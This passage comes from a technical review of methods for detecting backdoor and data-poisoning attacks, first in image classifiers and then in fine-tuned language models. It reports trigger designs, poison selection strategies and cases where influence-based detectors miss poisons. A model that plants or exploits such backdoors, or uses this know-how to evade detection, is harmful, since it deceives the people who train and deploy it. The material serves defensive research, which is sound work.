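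A stronger test used a different kind of attack, in which clean-label poisons make the network misclassify one particular test image without a trigger. This attack already adjusts the pixels of its poisons by gradient descent, so the researchers added an estimate of GAS to the loss it minimizes. The attacker cannot optimize the exact score, because GAS depends on the whole training run, which in turn depends on the poisons. The researchers therefore computed the estimate from four saved checkpoints of substitute networks.

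The AUPRC for finding the poisons fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The target image's average position in the FIT ranking worsened from 1.16 to 1.28, where 1 is the top. For one pair of classes, the clean-up removed only 17.5% of the poisons, but this stopped the attack on the target image.

None of these tests used a backdoor trigger optimized against GAS. Memory limits also restricted the stronger attack to 40 poisons instead of 50 and made it less successful. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the method may fail when an attack uses very few poisons, when poisons make up a large share of the data (such as 10%), or when they affect the target no more than clean examples do.

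### When a low score is correct

GAS measures whether two examples pull the network's parameters in the same direction, rather than estimating the effect of leaving one out. This helps in finding poisoned samples, which even an accurate leave-one-out estimate might miss.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a small test of influence functions on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images. Only two of the poisons were among the 190 training images with the highest scores. Influence functions approximate the effect of leaving an image out of training, so the researchers checked whether the approximation was at fault by retraining without single images. They trained 39 networks, covering the ten images with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, and every remaining poison. Many poisons had leave-one-out effects nearly as low as those of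 correct images, so a more precise estimate of the effect would not have solved the problem.

This fits the idea that the poisons substitute for one another, but it doesn't test the memorization score, which concerns a network's output on the removed example itself. With one retrained network per image, chance differences between training runs could also hide a small effect.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how large such chance differences can be. They trained small networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones (1,000 MNIST images) and handwritten As from Bs (about 800 images from a similar dataset, CoMNIST). They then changed only the random initial weights and checked whether the same training examples still had the most influence on each test image.

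| Estimator | Correlation between two initializations, digits | Correlation between two initializations, letters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| TracInCP | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cosine of the gradients at the end of training | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Leave-one-out effects from one initialization were almost unrelated to those from another, probably because one image among 1,000 easy ones has a tiny effect, so the result of a single retraining is mostly noise. Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores avoid much of this noise by averaging over thousands of networks.

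Averaging also helped here, but more for some methods than others. K and Søgaard averaged scores over 20 networks and compared them with averages over 20 others. The correlation for TracInCP was 0.94 on both the digits and the letters. For leave-one-out retraining, it was 0.60 on the digits but still near zero on the letters. For influence functions, it stayed near zero on both.

They then planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to 100 zeros and relabelling them as ones, and did the same with the letters. They trained 20 networks on each poisoned dataset and averaged each training example's influence on triggered test images. On the digits, every gradient-based method gave the poisoned images more influence on average than the clean images. On the letters, only the two versions of TracIn and the cosine method did. Scores from individual networks varied widely around these averages.

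The comparison used group averages, so it provides no detection rate, but it suggests caution about the usual practice of scoring a dataset with one trained network. Stable scores aren't necessarily useful either, since representer points were among the most consistent methods across initializations but failed to pick out the poisons among the letters.

### Detectors that need no triggered input

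Apart from self-influence, the main methods for a defender who has not yet seen an attack compare training examples with one another.

*A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses pairwise influence, or cross-influence between two training examples. For every pair, it uses influence functions to estimate how much removing one example would change the network's output on the other, and averages the two directions. It treats the training set as a graph whose edges are weighted by these averages, and searches for the group of examples with the strongest average connection. The datamodel detector of Khaddaj and colleagues uses the same idea but estimates the connections by retraining.

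The defender must also supply the number of poisons. Without a fixed group size, the strongest group would be the two examples with the strongest connection, since adding a third could only lower the average. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Sun and colleagues used the true number of poisons and removed one and a half times as many images, so at least a third of the removed images were clean.

They report attack success after retraining, but not the share of poisons found. With a poisoning rate of 5%, their better search method gave these results:

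| Trigger | Attack success without a defence | After removal by influence graph | After removal by the best rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small pixel pattern | 93.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Mixture of two images | 93.4% | 34.7% | 75.5% |
| Natural feature of the image | 93.4% | 41.1% | 82.6% |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 93.4% | 57.2% | 84.3% |

The method clearly beat its rivals on the less obvious triggers, but those backdoors still worked on a third to more than half of the triggered images. The paper lists the same success rate without a defense for all four attacks, which is surprising for triggers this different.

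Sun and colleagues did not renormalize their gradients, so the low-loss penalty should still weaken the connections between well-fitted poisons. This may matter less if the network fits its clean images almost equally well, because the penalty then weakens nearly all the connections. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. A set of 50,000 training images has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the search time grows with the cube of the dataset's size, so doubling the data makes the search take eight times as long.

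*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each training example changes the network's parameters, rather than a particular output, and looks for poisons in this "influence space". The defender needs the training data and a trained network, but doesn't have to choose a second example. Self-influence is a single number for each example, whereas this estimate has both a size and a direction. Poisons could therefore stand out because they change the parameters in the same direction, even if each changes them only slightly.

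The researchers tested eight backdoor attacks, comparing influence space with the usual approach, which looks for poisons in the network's internal representations of its inputs. The silhouette score, a measure of how cleanly two groups separate, was 122% higher on average in influence space. Attack success averaged 3.8% over three datasets with the defence in influence space and 47.2% with the one that used internal representations. These results show that the poisons separated well and that removing the suspects weakened the attacks, but they don't measure how many clean images a defender would lose.

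### Starting from one triggered image

A defender who has caught a single misclassified input can use cross-influence directly. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from such an input and uses EK-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian that makes influence functions practical for larger networks.

1. For each training image, they estimate how strongly it supports the network's output on the affected test image.
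2. They make several altered copies of the test image. Each copy gets a random label and an ordinary change such as blurring, rotation or a shift in colour.
3. They repeat the estimate for each copy with its new label, and calculate how much each training image's support has changed.
4. They flag a training image if its support drops sharply for nearly all the copies.

Poisoned samples support the combination of the trigger and the attacker's label, so changing the label sharply reduces their influence. A clean image's influence may also drop for some of the copies, but rarely for nearly all of them.

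Li and colleagues compared Δ-Influence with plain EK-FAC influence scores on ResNet-18 networks. They used three attacks: a patch in the corner of the image, a faint pattern spread over the whole image (the frequency trigger), and Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes the network misclassify one chosen test image. They used 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, they used 350 for the patch and 125 for each of the other attacks. Each cell in the table gives the figure for plain EK-FAC first, then the one for Δ-Influence.

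| Dataset and attack | Poisons found | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1% / 99.1% | 2.8% / 17.6% | 0.87 / 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% / 100% | 2.9% / 13.3% | 0.89 / 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% / 19.4% | 0.8% / 3.3% | 0.57 / 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0% / 96.9% | 3.2% / 37.3% | 0.71 / 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% / 100% | 0.9% / 2.9% | 0.94 / 0.96 |
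| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% / 62.4% | 0.4% / 2.1% | 0.68 / 0.75 |

Δ-Influence found nearly all the backdoor poisons, but most of the images it flagged were clean. For the patch on CIFAR-10, its precision was 17.6%, which means it flagged about 2,300 of the 49,500 clean images. Plain EK-FAC flagged more than 11,000 clean images and missed a third of the poisons. Li and colleagues then removed the flagged images and retrained, which brought attack success below 5% in all six settings with Δ-Influence and in three with EK-FAC.

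Label changes accounted for most of the detections. With label changes alone, the method found 97.5% of the patch poisons on CIFAR-10, but its precision was only 4.0%. With image changes alone, it found 68.9% at a precision of 14.4%. Using more than one affected test image also reduced false positives. On Imagenette, with a patch on 10% of the training images, the method found every poison with either one or five affected images, but precision rose from 49.0% with one to 66.7% with five, and using ten brought almost no further improvement.

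On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged fewer than a fifth of the Witches' Brew poisons, and its AUROC was worse than chance, yet removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed only the poisons it had missed, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that a few poisons caused nearly all of the attack's effect. That seems plausible, but the first removal also took out about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have helped the attack too.

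### Retrieving 50 poisons among thousands

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* used 50 poisons for each of ten triggers in the test mentioned earlier. For a triggered test image, it counted how many of that trigger's 50 poisons each method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Share of the 50 poisons in the top 50 |
|---|---:|
| InfoLoss | 100% |
| Similarity of internal features | 98.5% |
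| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 5.8% |
| Random order | 1.1% |
| Dot product of gradients at the end of training | 1.0% |
| TRAK, a scalable relative of influence functions | 0.9% |

InfoLoss, the paper's own method, asks how much more uncertain the output would be without a set of training examples. If $S$ is the set, $D$ is all the training data, and $f_*$ is the output on the triggered image, then

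$$\text{InfoLoss}(S)=H[f_*\mid D\setminus S]-H[f_*\mid D],$$

where $H$ here stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and not for the Hessian. A trained network gives one fixed output, so the researchers approximate it by a statistical model in which outputs have a range of plausible values. That model uses gradients of the network's output, not of its loss. There is no error factor in those gradients, so a poison doesn't lose influence merely because the network fits it well. InfoLoss also scores images as a set, which lets it account for poisons that can replace one another.

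However, the simple similarity method, which uses no gradients, did almost as well. It compares the activity in the network's second-to-last layer for the test image and each training image. The triggers were small, fixed black-and-white patterns, and apparently made the network respond to the poisons in similar ways. The test therefore shows that loss-based gradient scores can miss poisons that other methods find easily, but it is weak evidence that a defender needs an information-theoretic method.

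The result for EK-FAC is consistent with its AUROC of 0.87 on the patch attack in Li and colleagues' experiments, because a score can rank most poisons above most clean images and still leave a defender with a list that is more than 90% clean. With 50 poisons to find and 50 places at the top, the precision is also 5.8%, close to the 2.8% that Li and colleagues measured. In the InfoLoss test, influence functions often placed one correct poison at or near the top, which can alert a defender to an attack, but the defender still has to find the rest.

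Starting again from one known poison may not work. Li and colleagues tried this with the Witches' Brew attack, using a known training poison in place of the affected test image. On CIFAR-10, the method found 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it found 84.0%, more than it had from the test image, and retraining stopped the attack. They suggest that poisons affect one another less than they jointly affect the target. A known poison might be a more reliable starting point for an ordinary backdoor, whose poisons share a trigger that Witches' Brew lacks.

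## Loss, forgetting and curvature records during training

Influence methods need a gradient for every training example, and often an approximate Hessian as well. A defender who trains the network can keep much simpler records during training. Researchers have used three of them as proxies for memorization that take little compute: how fast an example's loss falls, how often the network learns the example and then gets it wrong again, and how sharply the loss curves when the input changes slightly.

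### What each record measures

An informal argument links how quickly an example's loss falls to its memorization score. If the rest of the training data predicts an example's label, updates on other examples also lower this example's loss, so it should fall quickly. Such an example also has a low memorization score. The two measures correspond only loosely, because a network could memorize an isolated example quickly, or take many epochs (passes through the data) to learn something it could eventually have learned from the other examples.

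Toneva and colleagues introduced the forgetting event, which occurs when the network gives an example its training label at one check and a different label at the next. An image whose results are wrong, right, wrong, right, right has one forgetting event. Frequent forgetting suggests that updates on other examples push the network away from this example's label, as they would for a memorized exception. A count of zero is ambiguous because the network may have learned the example and never forgotten it, or never learned it at all.

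Input loss curvature has a closer tie to the memorization score. It is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input's pixels:

$$\text{Curv}(z)=\operatorname{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2 L(z)\right).$$

Input curvature is calculated from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, whereas influence functions use the Hessian with respect to the parameters. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who found that curvature closely matched Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores and took about a thousandth of the computation. When Ravikumar and colleagues used a single trained network to rank ImageNet photographs by curvature, those with the lowest curvature were typical of their class and those with the highest were rare or difficult.

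They also prove an upper bound. If the loss never exceeds $B$, then under their assumptions, and with high probability,

$$|\text{mem}(i)|\le \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Curv}_{\setminus i}(z_i)\right]+c,$$

where $\text{Curv}_{\setminus i}$ is the curvature in a network trained without example $i$. The constant $c$ is the same for every example, but it can be huge. One of its terms is about $4m$ times the generalization gap divided by $B$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and a gap of 1% of $B$, that term is about 2,000, and a memorization score can't exceed 1 anyway. The better evidence for using curvature is therefore the measured match with memorization scores.

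### How fast the loss on poisons falls

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on the poisons than on the clean images. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisons was almost zero after two epochs. The three attacks whose loss fell more slowly also had the lowest success rates, although two of them still worked more than 99% of the time.

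The loss on poisons also fell faster when there were more of them. This supports the learned-rule account, as do the rising margins in Khaddaj and colleagues' retraining experiments. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker all but needs a trigger that the model learns quickly, since one that is hard to learn would require many more poisons.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *BackdoorBench* for three attacks, varying the number of poisons and the strength of the trigger. They too found that the network learned the poisons faster in most settings. The exceptions came from BadNets, the patch attack, where the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisons than on clean images, even though the backdoor worked well by the end of training. They suspect the patch was too small to withstand augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Li and colleagues trained their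 backdoored networks without augmentation, which may explain why their BadNets poisons were so easy to learn. Slow learning is therefore not good evidence that a network has stored its poisons as exceptions.

Wu and colleagues also recorded gradients for an attack that blends a faint image into each poison. The poisons' gradients agreed with one another more than the clean images' did, as expected if the model learns one rule from all the poisons. But part of the agreement must come from the label, because the poisons all had the same label and the clean images had ten different ones. The poisons also had larger gradients on average, especially in the early epochs, so their TracIn self-influence could still be high if it includes very early checkpoints.

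### Why a loss cut-off is not enough

Li and colleagues warn that deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs does not work well, partly because their loss curves are averages. Suppose that 4,750 of 5,000 poisons have a loss of 0.01 and the other 250 have a loss of 2. The average is only 0.11, but a low-loss cut-off would leave those 250 in the training set, and some of the attacks Li and colleagues tested needed only 50 or 100 poisons.

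After about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss, so a cut-off would remove them along with the poisons.

Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap between clean and poisoned losses during training. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, they reverse the sign of that loss in the training objective, so the next update pushes it back up. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for the correction to stop it. They then select the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and spend the remaining epochs raising the loss on those examples while training normally on the rest. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Without the correction, far more of the selected 1% were clean.

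Even with the correction, the selection can fail completely. Wu and colleagues tried it on the clean-label attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. All 500 selected images were poisons when 10% of the data was poisoned, but none were at 5%, where a random selection would have contained about 25. At 5%, the poisons must have been harder to fit than the easiest clean images. The 10% setting was also unusually favourable to the defender, because a clean-label attack of that size on CIFAR-10 uses every image in the target class.

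### Planted sequences and random noise

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared backdoors with noise, which has no rule to learn. They trained small language models on number sequences or Wikipedia text and altered a small part of the training data in one of two ways. To add noise, they randomly shifted some of a sequence's tokens up or down by one. To add a backdoor, they replaced everything after a trigger with repetitions of a single token. For example, if the trigger is 10 and the repeated token is 2, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 becomes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2.

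The models learned the backdoor sequences in fewer epochs than the noise. The researchers then prompted each trained model with the start of an altered sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the rest exactly.

| Model trained on | Noise sequences reproduced | Backdoor sequences reproduced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number sequences | 34.7% | 99.5% |
| Wikipedia text | 13.1% | 100% |

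This is close to a direct comparison of exceptions and rules. A model can only reproduce random shifts by storing them, but it can reproduce every backdoor sequence by learning the rule "after 10, repeat 2". So the word "memorized" is misleading for the backdoor, since sequences that follow a learned rule should have memorization scores close to zero.

The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference because the test was harder for noise. The researchers prompted the model with the original start of the noise sequence, without the shifts used in training.

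They also tried dropping high-loss examples during training. In the number model, this cut the share of reproduced noise sequences from 34.7% to 12.0% but left the backdoor at 99.2%, as we would expect if the backdoor sequences had a low loss. This pattern does not hold generally, since in the Wikipedia model the backdoor figure fell to 13.6% and the noise figure hardly changed.

### Collecting poisons by their low loss

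Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, agree that no fixed cut-off separates poisons from clean data, since some clean images end up with a similar loss. Their method, HARVEY, uses low loss only as a starting point. It measures loss by

$$\ell = C(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the example's label and $C$ is a constant. The factor $1-p$ is the same error factor that makes gradient-based scores low for well-fitted poisons. Here its small size helps the defender.

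1. They train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs and treat the half of the images with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. They train a new network on the suspects and then briefly train it to get the other images wrong. This strengthens the backdoor and weakens the network's ability to do the ordinary task.
3. They sort the whole dataset again with this network. Any image with a loss below $C/2$, meaning that the network gives its label a probability above one half, becomes a suspect.
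4. They continue training on the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss, and repeat. The split settles after about ten rounds.
5. By then the network favours the attacker's target class so heavily that most clean images of that class are suspects too. They use the network from the first round to pick these out and return them to the clean set.
6. They discard the remaining suspects and train a final network on the clean set.

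On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, HARVEY flagged an average of 99.7% of the poisons across six attacks, with a precision of 66%. For an attack with 5,000 poisons, that means discarding about 2,600 clean images. Despite the lost data, average accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. Attack success stayed below 2%.

Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the data. A smaller attack would probably be harder to find this way. If there were 75 poisons, they would make up at most 0.3% of the 25,000 suspects in the first round, and a network trained on those suspects might learn more about easy clean images than about the trigger.

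### When poisons have the higher loss

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues describe Telltale, a 2025 detector that does not assume poisons have a low loss, because they had found attacks for which this is false. With an ordinary patch trigger, the average loss on poisons was always lower than on clean images. With a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from one chosen class, it was often higher. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that used just 25 poisons, it was always higher.

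A source-specific backdoor requires the network to learn a more complicated rule. In the experiment, airplanes with the trigger were labeled "automobile", but the training set also contained triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, so the network had to respond to the trigger only when it appeared on an airplane. The backdoor worked on 96.5% of triggered airplanes and 2.3% of triggered images from other classes. A high loss on poisons can therefore reflect a rule that is hard to learn. Narcissus is harder to explain, because its labels were correct and its backdoor still worked 98% of the time.

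Telltale records every example's loss at each epoch of normal training. It discards the losses from before the network converged, compresses the rest, and applies a Fourier transform, which describes how strongly the loss fluctuates at different frequencies. A clustering algorithm then separates examples with unusual fluctuations from the others. The defender doesn't need clean data or a guess at the number of poisons.

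| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Share of data poisoned | Poisons found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Blended image | 1% | 99.8% | 0.14% |
| Warped image | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| Faint pattern that differs for each image | 1% | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| Source-specific patch | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |

The small percentages in the last column can still mean many false alarms. For Narcissus, Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisons but also flagged about 300 clean images, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisons. On an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, it flagged 1.24% of the images, or about 620.

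Discarding the early part of the record helped Telltale a lot. With the whole record, it found 90.2% of the patch poisons and flagged 2.13% of the clean images. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* does the opposite and uses early losses, and the two approaches probably make different mistakes. Methods that collect low-loss examples tend to flag easy clean images, whereas the trained network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged in the warping attack.

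Gao and colleagues also checked the poisons that Telltale missed. The network did not give the attacker's label to 40 of the 67 missed in the warping attack, or to 9 of the 14 missed in the attack with a different pattern for each image. Memorization scores would probably have missed these 49 poisons as well, because the network did not fit them.

### Poisons that the network forgets

Average losses and detection rates reveal little about how poisons differ from one another. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, counted forgetting events for each poison separately. They blended a faint trigger image into CIFAR-10 pictures, gave them the target label, and added them to the training set in a ratio of 5 to every 100 clean images. While training a VGG-16, an image network, they found:

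| Forgetting events during training | Share of poisons |
|---|---:|
| None | 66.1% |
| One | 17.0% |
| Two or more | 16.9% |

To see which poisons mattered, the researchers removed increasing numbers of them and measured attack success again. Removing poisons at random weakened the backdoor from the start. When they removed the least-forgotten poisons first, attack success hardly changed until about 40% were gone. It fell quickly only after about 60%, when they began to remove poisons that the network had forgotten. The follow-up paper *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* also reports the reverse test, in which removing the most-forgotten poisons first reduced attack success the most.

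Most poisons were never forgotten, and many of these could be removed without harming the backdoor, as the learned-rule account predicts. Xia and colleagues also found that adding more poisons mainly increased the number that were never forgotten, while the number forgotten more than once stayed about the same.

The forgettable minority of images may matter so much to the attack because their content competes strongly with the trigger, which might teach the network to follow the trigger even against contrary evidence. Later attacks use this by choosing hard samples to poison.

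A forgettable poison is not necessarily a memorized exception. In the same paper, poisons chosen at random reached 97% attack success at a lower ratio of 3.5 to 100. By the relation derived earlier, their average memorization score should be about 0.03, so at most about one in eight could score 0.25 or more. This limit is somewhat loose because the unaltered originals stayed in the training set. Still, a third of the poisons were forgotten at least once, so many of these probably had low memorization scores. A network can misclassify an example for an epoch in the middle of training even if networks trained without that example would reliably predict its label by the end.

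### Curvature around poisons

Theory gives only a rough idea of how much curvature to expect around a poison. With two classes and the logistic loss, if the network's raw output is roughly linear near the image, the curvature is

$$\text{Curv}(z)\approx p(1-p)\,\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. For a poison that the network fits with probability 0.9999, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0001, while for a photograph fitted with probability 0.9 it is 0.09. The poison would then have about 900 times less curvature if $w$ were equally long for both. But a small trigger can only change the prediction if the output is very sensitive to a few pixels, which makes $w$ longer. In this example it would have to be 30 times as long to cancel the difference.

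Wu and colleagues measured a different kind of curvature, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. For several triggers that are the same on every image, the loss surface was flatter for poisons than for clean images. It could be very sharp for triggers that vary between images and for the fixed BadNets patch. These measurements are averages over samples of images, so they do not describe individual poisons.

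*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* does measure curvature for individual images, but only in the direction of the trigger. If $k$ is the trigger, the measure for an image $x$ is

$$\lVert \nabla_x L(x+k)-\nabla_x L(x)\rVert,$$

the change in the input gradient when the trigger is added. Poisons selected by a search that favours frequent forgetting had lower values than randomly chosen ones. The relationship was not simple, however. Using only the images with the lowest values gave a weaker backdoor than a random choice, and so did using only those with the highest. The researchers suggest that both selections contained too little variety.

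The most useful poisons look hard by their forgetting counts but easy by this curvature measure. These results are compatible because forgetting counts track changes in the prediction during training, while the curvature measure compares a trained network's loss with and without the trigger. Low curvature by this measure does not establish that a poison has a low memorization score, because the evidence linking curvature to memorization uses the sum over all input directions. A poison could have little curvature towards the trigger and a great deal in other directions.

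## Detection tests on fine-tuned language models

Influence scores might work better on fine-tuned language models than on the image classifiers described so far. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so a single example can matter more, and a defender can choose which of the many tokens in a language model's answer to score.

### The claim that poisons stand out

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, argue that poisons in fine-tuning data have unusually large influence. They studied models that summarize documents. Their attacker changed some training summaries by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, altering a fact, or skewing the portrayal of a demographic group. They reason that a clean document-summary pair resembles many others in the training data, so it pushes the model in a direction it already follows. A positive document with a negative summary conflicts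 with those pairs, and fitting it takes a large change in the parameters.

The detector first estimates each training pair's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents with DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions, and keeps the 20% of pairs with the largest average scores, ignoring the sign. It then checks the content of those pairs. For example, a sentiment classifier flags summaries whose tone is the opposite of the document's, and other filters flag toxic language or claims that the document does not support.

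With 10% of the data poisoned, the first step caught 71% to 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack, whereas a random fifth of the data would contain 20%. In a training set of 10,000 pairs, the top fifth would hold 710 to 860 of the 1,000 poisons, along with at least 1,140 clean pairs. Influence narrows the search considerably, but the content filters must account for much of the final precision of 86% to 96%.

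Some of the figures conflict. The description of the method puts 87% to 89% of the poisons in the top fifth, which is higher than any of the detailed results. In almost every case, the final recall (84% to 94%) is also higher than the share of poisons that reached the filters. This is impossible if both figures count all the poisons, so the recall may cover only those in the top fifth. If so, the detector would find 80% of all poisons in the best case, where the first step caught 86% and the filters kept 93% of those.

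These poisons also had no trigger, so they resemble ordinary labelling errors more than backdoor poisons. Thota and Nilizadeh measured influence on clean documents, where a backdoored model behaves normally, so backdoor poisons might well rank low on their score. That would undermine their suggestion that defenders without trusted data treat low-influence examples as probably clean and use them for validation.

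In another test, the attacker spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, and recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The lower figure is still surprisingly high, because the detector discards four fifths of the data at the first step and two thirds of these poisons were supposed to lie outside the high-influence group.

### Gradient length in a backdoored model

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on poisons with a trigger. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each training answer consisted of an explanation followed by the letter of a choice. In 500 poisons, the explanation was correct but the letter was wrong.

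The backdoor's trigger was a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, but the note led to a wrong answer only if the question was also marked as part of a "Review Set". Another 500 training examples had the same note on "Practice Set" questions and kept their correct answers, so a detector that flagged every example with the trigger would flag as many harmless examples as poisons. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of new triggered Review Set questions. Accuracy stayed at about 94% both on triggered Practice Set questions and on Review Set questions without the trigger.

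One score was the length of each example's gradient, which ranks examples in the same order as TracIn self-influence at a single checkpoint. The table shows how well this score ranked the poisons in three models. For comparison, poisons make up 10% of a random selection.

| Model | Attack success | AUROC of gradient length | Poisons among the 10% with the longest gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 0.570 | 8.5% |
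| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.591 | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 0.657 | 9.5% |

The AUROC was above chance in every model, but the top of the ranking contained slightly fewer poisons than a random selection would. Poisons must therefore have been less common among the very shortest gradients but no more common among the longest, which doesn't help a defender who works down from the top. When the researchers removed the 500 examples with the longest gradients from Qwen's training data and fine-tuned it again, the attack still succeeded 80.8% of the time.

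The low-loss penalty may explain part of this result, since the models had learned to give the attacker's answer to most triggered questions. The design of the poisons probably matters too, because only one letter in each poisoned answer was wrong and most of the gradient came from an explanation as correct as any other. A poison with a long malicious answer might have a larger gradient.

Gradient length worked best in Llama, where the backdoor was weakest. We would expect this if poisons stand out less as a model learns the rule. If the models fit their poisons, the relation between attack success and memorization implies that the average memorization score is at most about 0.5 in Llama and about 0.2 in the other two models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways.

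### Scoring the attacker's answer

Li and colleagues got much better results with cross-influence, but the results depended on which part of the model's output they measured. In their notation, an influence estimate needs a behaviour $B$, which is some number computed from the model's output on a chosen input $q$. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, which has input $x$, the change in that behaviour is approximately

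$$-\eta\; s_B(q)^{\top}\,K(q,x)\;s_\ell(z).$$

Here $s_\ell(z)$ describes the model's error on the training example, and $K(q,x)$ describes how strongly a parameter change that alters the output on $x$ also alters the output on $q$. The remaining factor, $s_B(q)$, describes how the behaviour depends on the output for $q$. Most studies use the loss on $q$ as the behaviour, but the formula allows others.

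The researchers took triggered questions from the Review Set as $q$ and compared four behaviours: the loss averaged over the whole response, the loss on the explanation alone, the logit of the attacker's answer, and the margin by which that logit exceeded the best competing answer's. A logit is the raw score the model gives to an answer letter before converting its scores into probabilities.

This table compares some of the resulting rankings by AUPRC. A random ranking scores about 0.1.

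| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient length | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.130 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.492 | 0.258 | 0.626 |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| TracIn, logit of the attacker's answer | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.464 |

In Qwen, TracIn computed on the answer logit put 421 of the 500 poisons in its top 500 and almost none of the harmless triggered examples. Computed on the loss over the explanation, it was no better than chance (0.104). This makes sense because the explanations in the poisons were correct. Averaging the loss over the whole response combines the one wrong letter with many correct tokens, which weakens the signal.

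Three other gradient methods, which used the answer logit but not multiple checkpoints, reached an AUPRC of only about 0.2 in Qwen with the same behaviour. TracIn may have done better because it uses early checkpoints, which also helped it in the experiment with handwritten zeros. Replacing the loss on $q$ with a logit removes the error factor for the test question, but not the one for the training example.

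Harmless examples containing the trigger made up about 21% of the top tenth ranked by representation similarity, roughly twice their share of a random selection. The method seems to have detected the trigger phrase without distinguishing the context in which it mattered. Its results also varied a lot between training runs.

A second experiment shows how much the two error terms in the formula matter. The researchers corrupted 500 answers in another copy of the dataset, without a trigger. Representation similarity alone was no better than chance at finding them, with an AUPRC of 0.100. Neither error term was enough on its own, but multiplying the similarity by both the error on the training example and the dependence of the behaviour on the output raised the AUPRC to 0.984.

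Self-influence can't focus on the attack in this way, because its only input is the training example. To get the better scores, a defender must catch a triggered question and identify the attacker's answer. When the questions lacked the trigger, TracIn's AUPRC for the same wrong answers fell from 0.872 to 0.308.

### Removing most of the poisons

The same study then retrained Qwen without the 500 examples that each method ranked highest. Using TracIn and the answer logit left about 79 poisons in the training set, and attack success dropped to 5.3%. Using the answer margin left about 127, and attack success was 5.1%. Removing all 500 poisons resulted in 5.0% attack success.

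Gradient similarity with the answer logit was at the other extreme. It removed about 112 poisons and left 388, and attack success hardly changed, at 79.5%. Removing more than a fifth of the poisons therefore had almost no effect on the backdoor, but the model could not learn it when only a quarter remained. We would expect this if the poisons were interchangeable.

Retraining results are noisy. In one comparison, removing a selection that contained only 11% of the poisons lowered average attack success to 62%, with a very large spread across the three runs. Removing a similar selection made with a different score left average attack success at about 80%. A defender who retrained only once might have concluded that the first selection included important samples.

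### Several triggers at once

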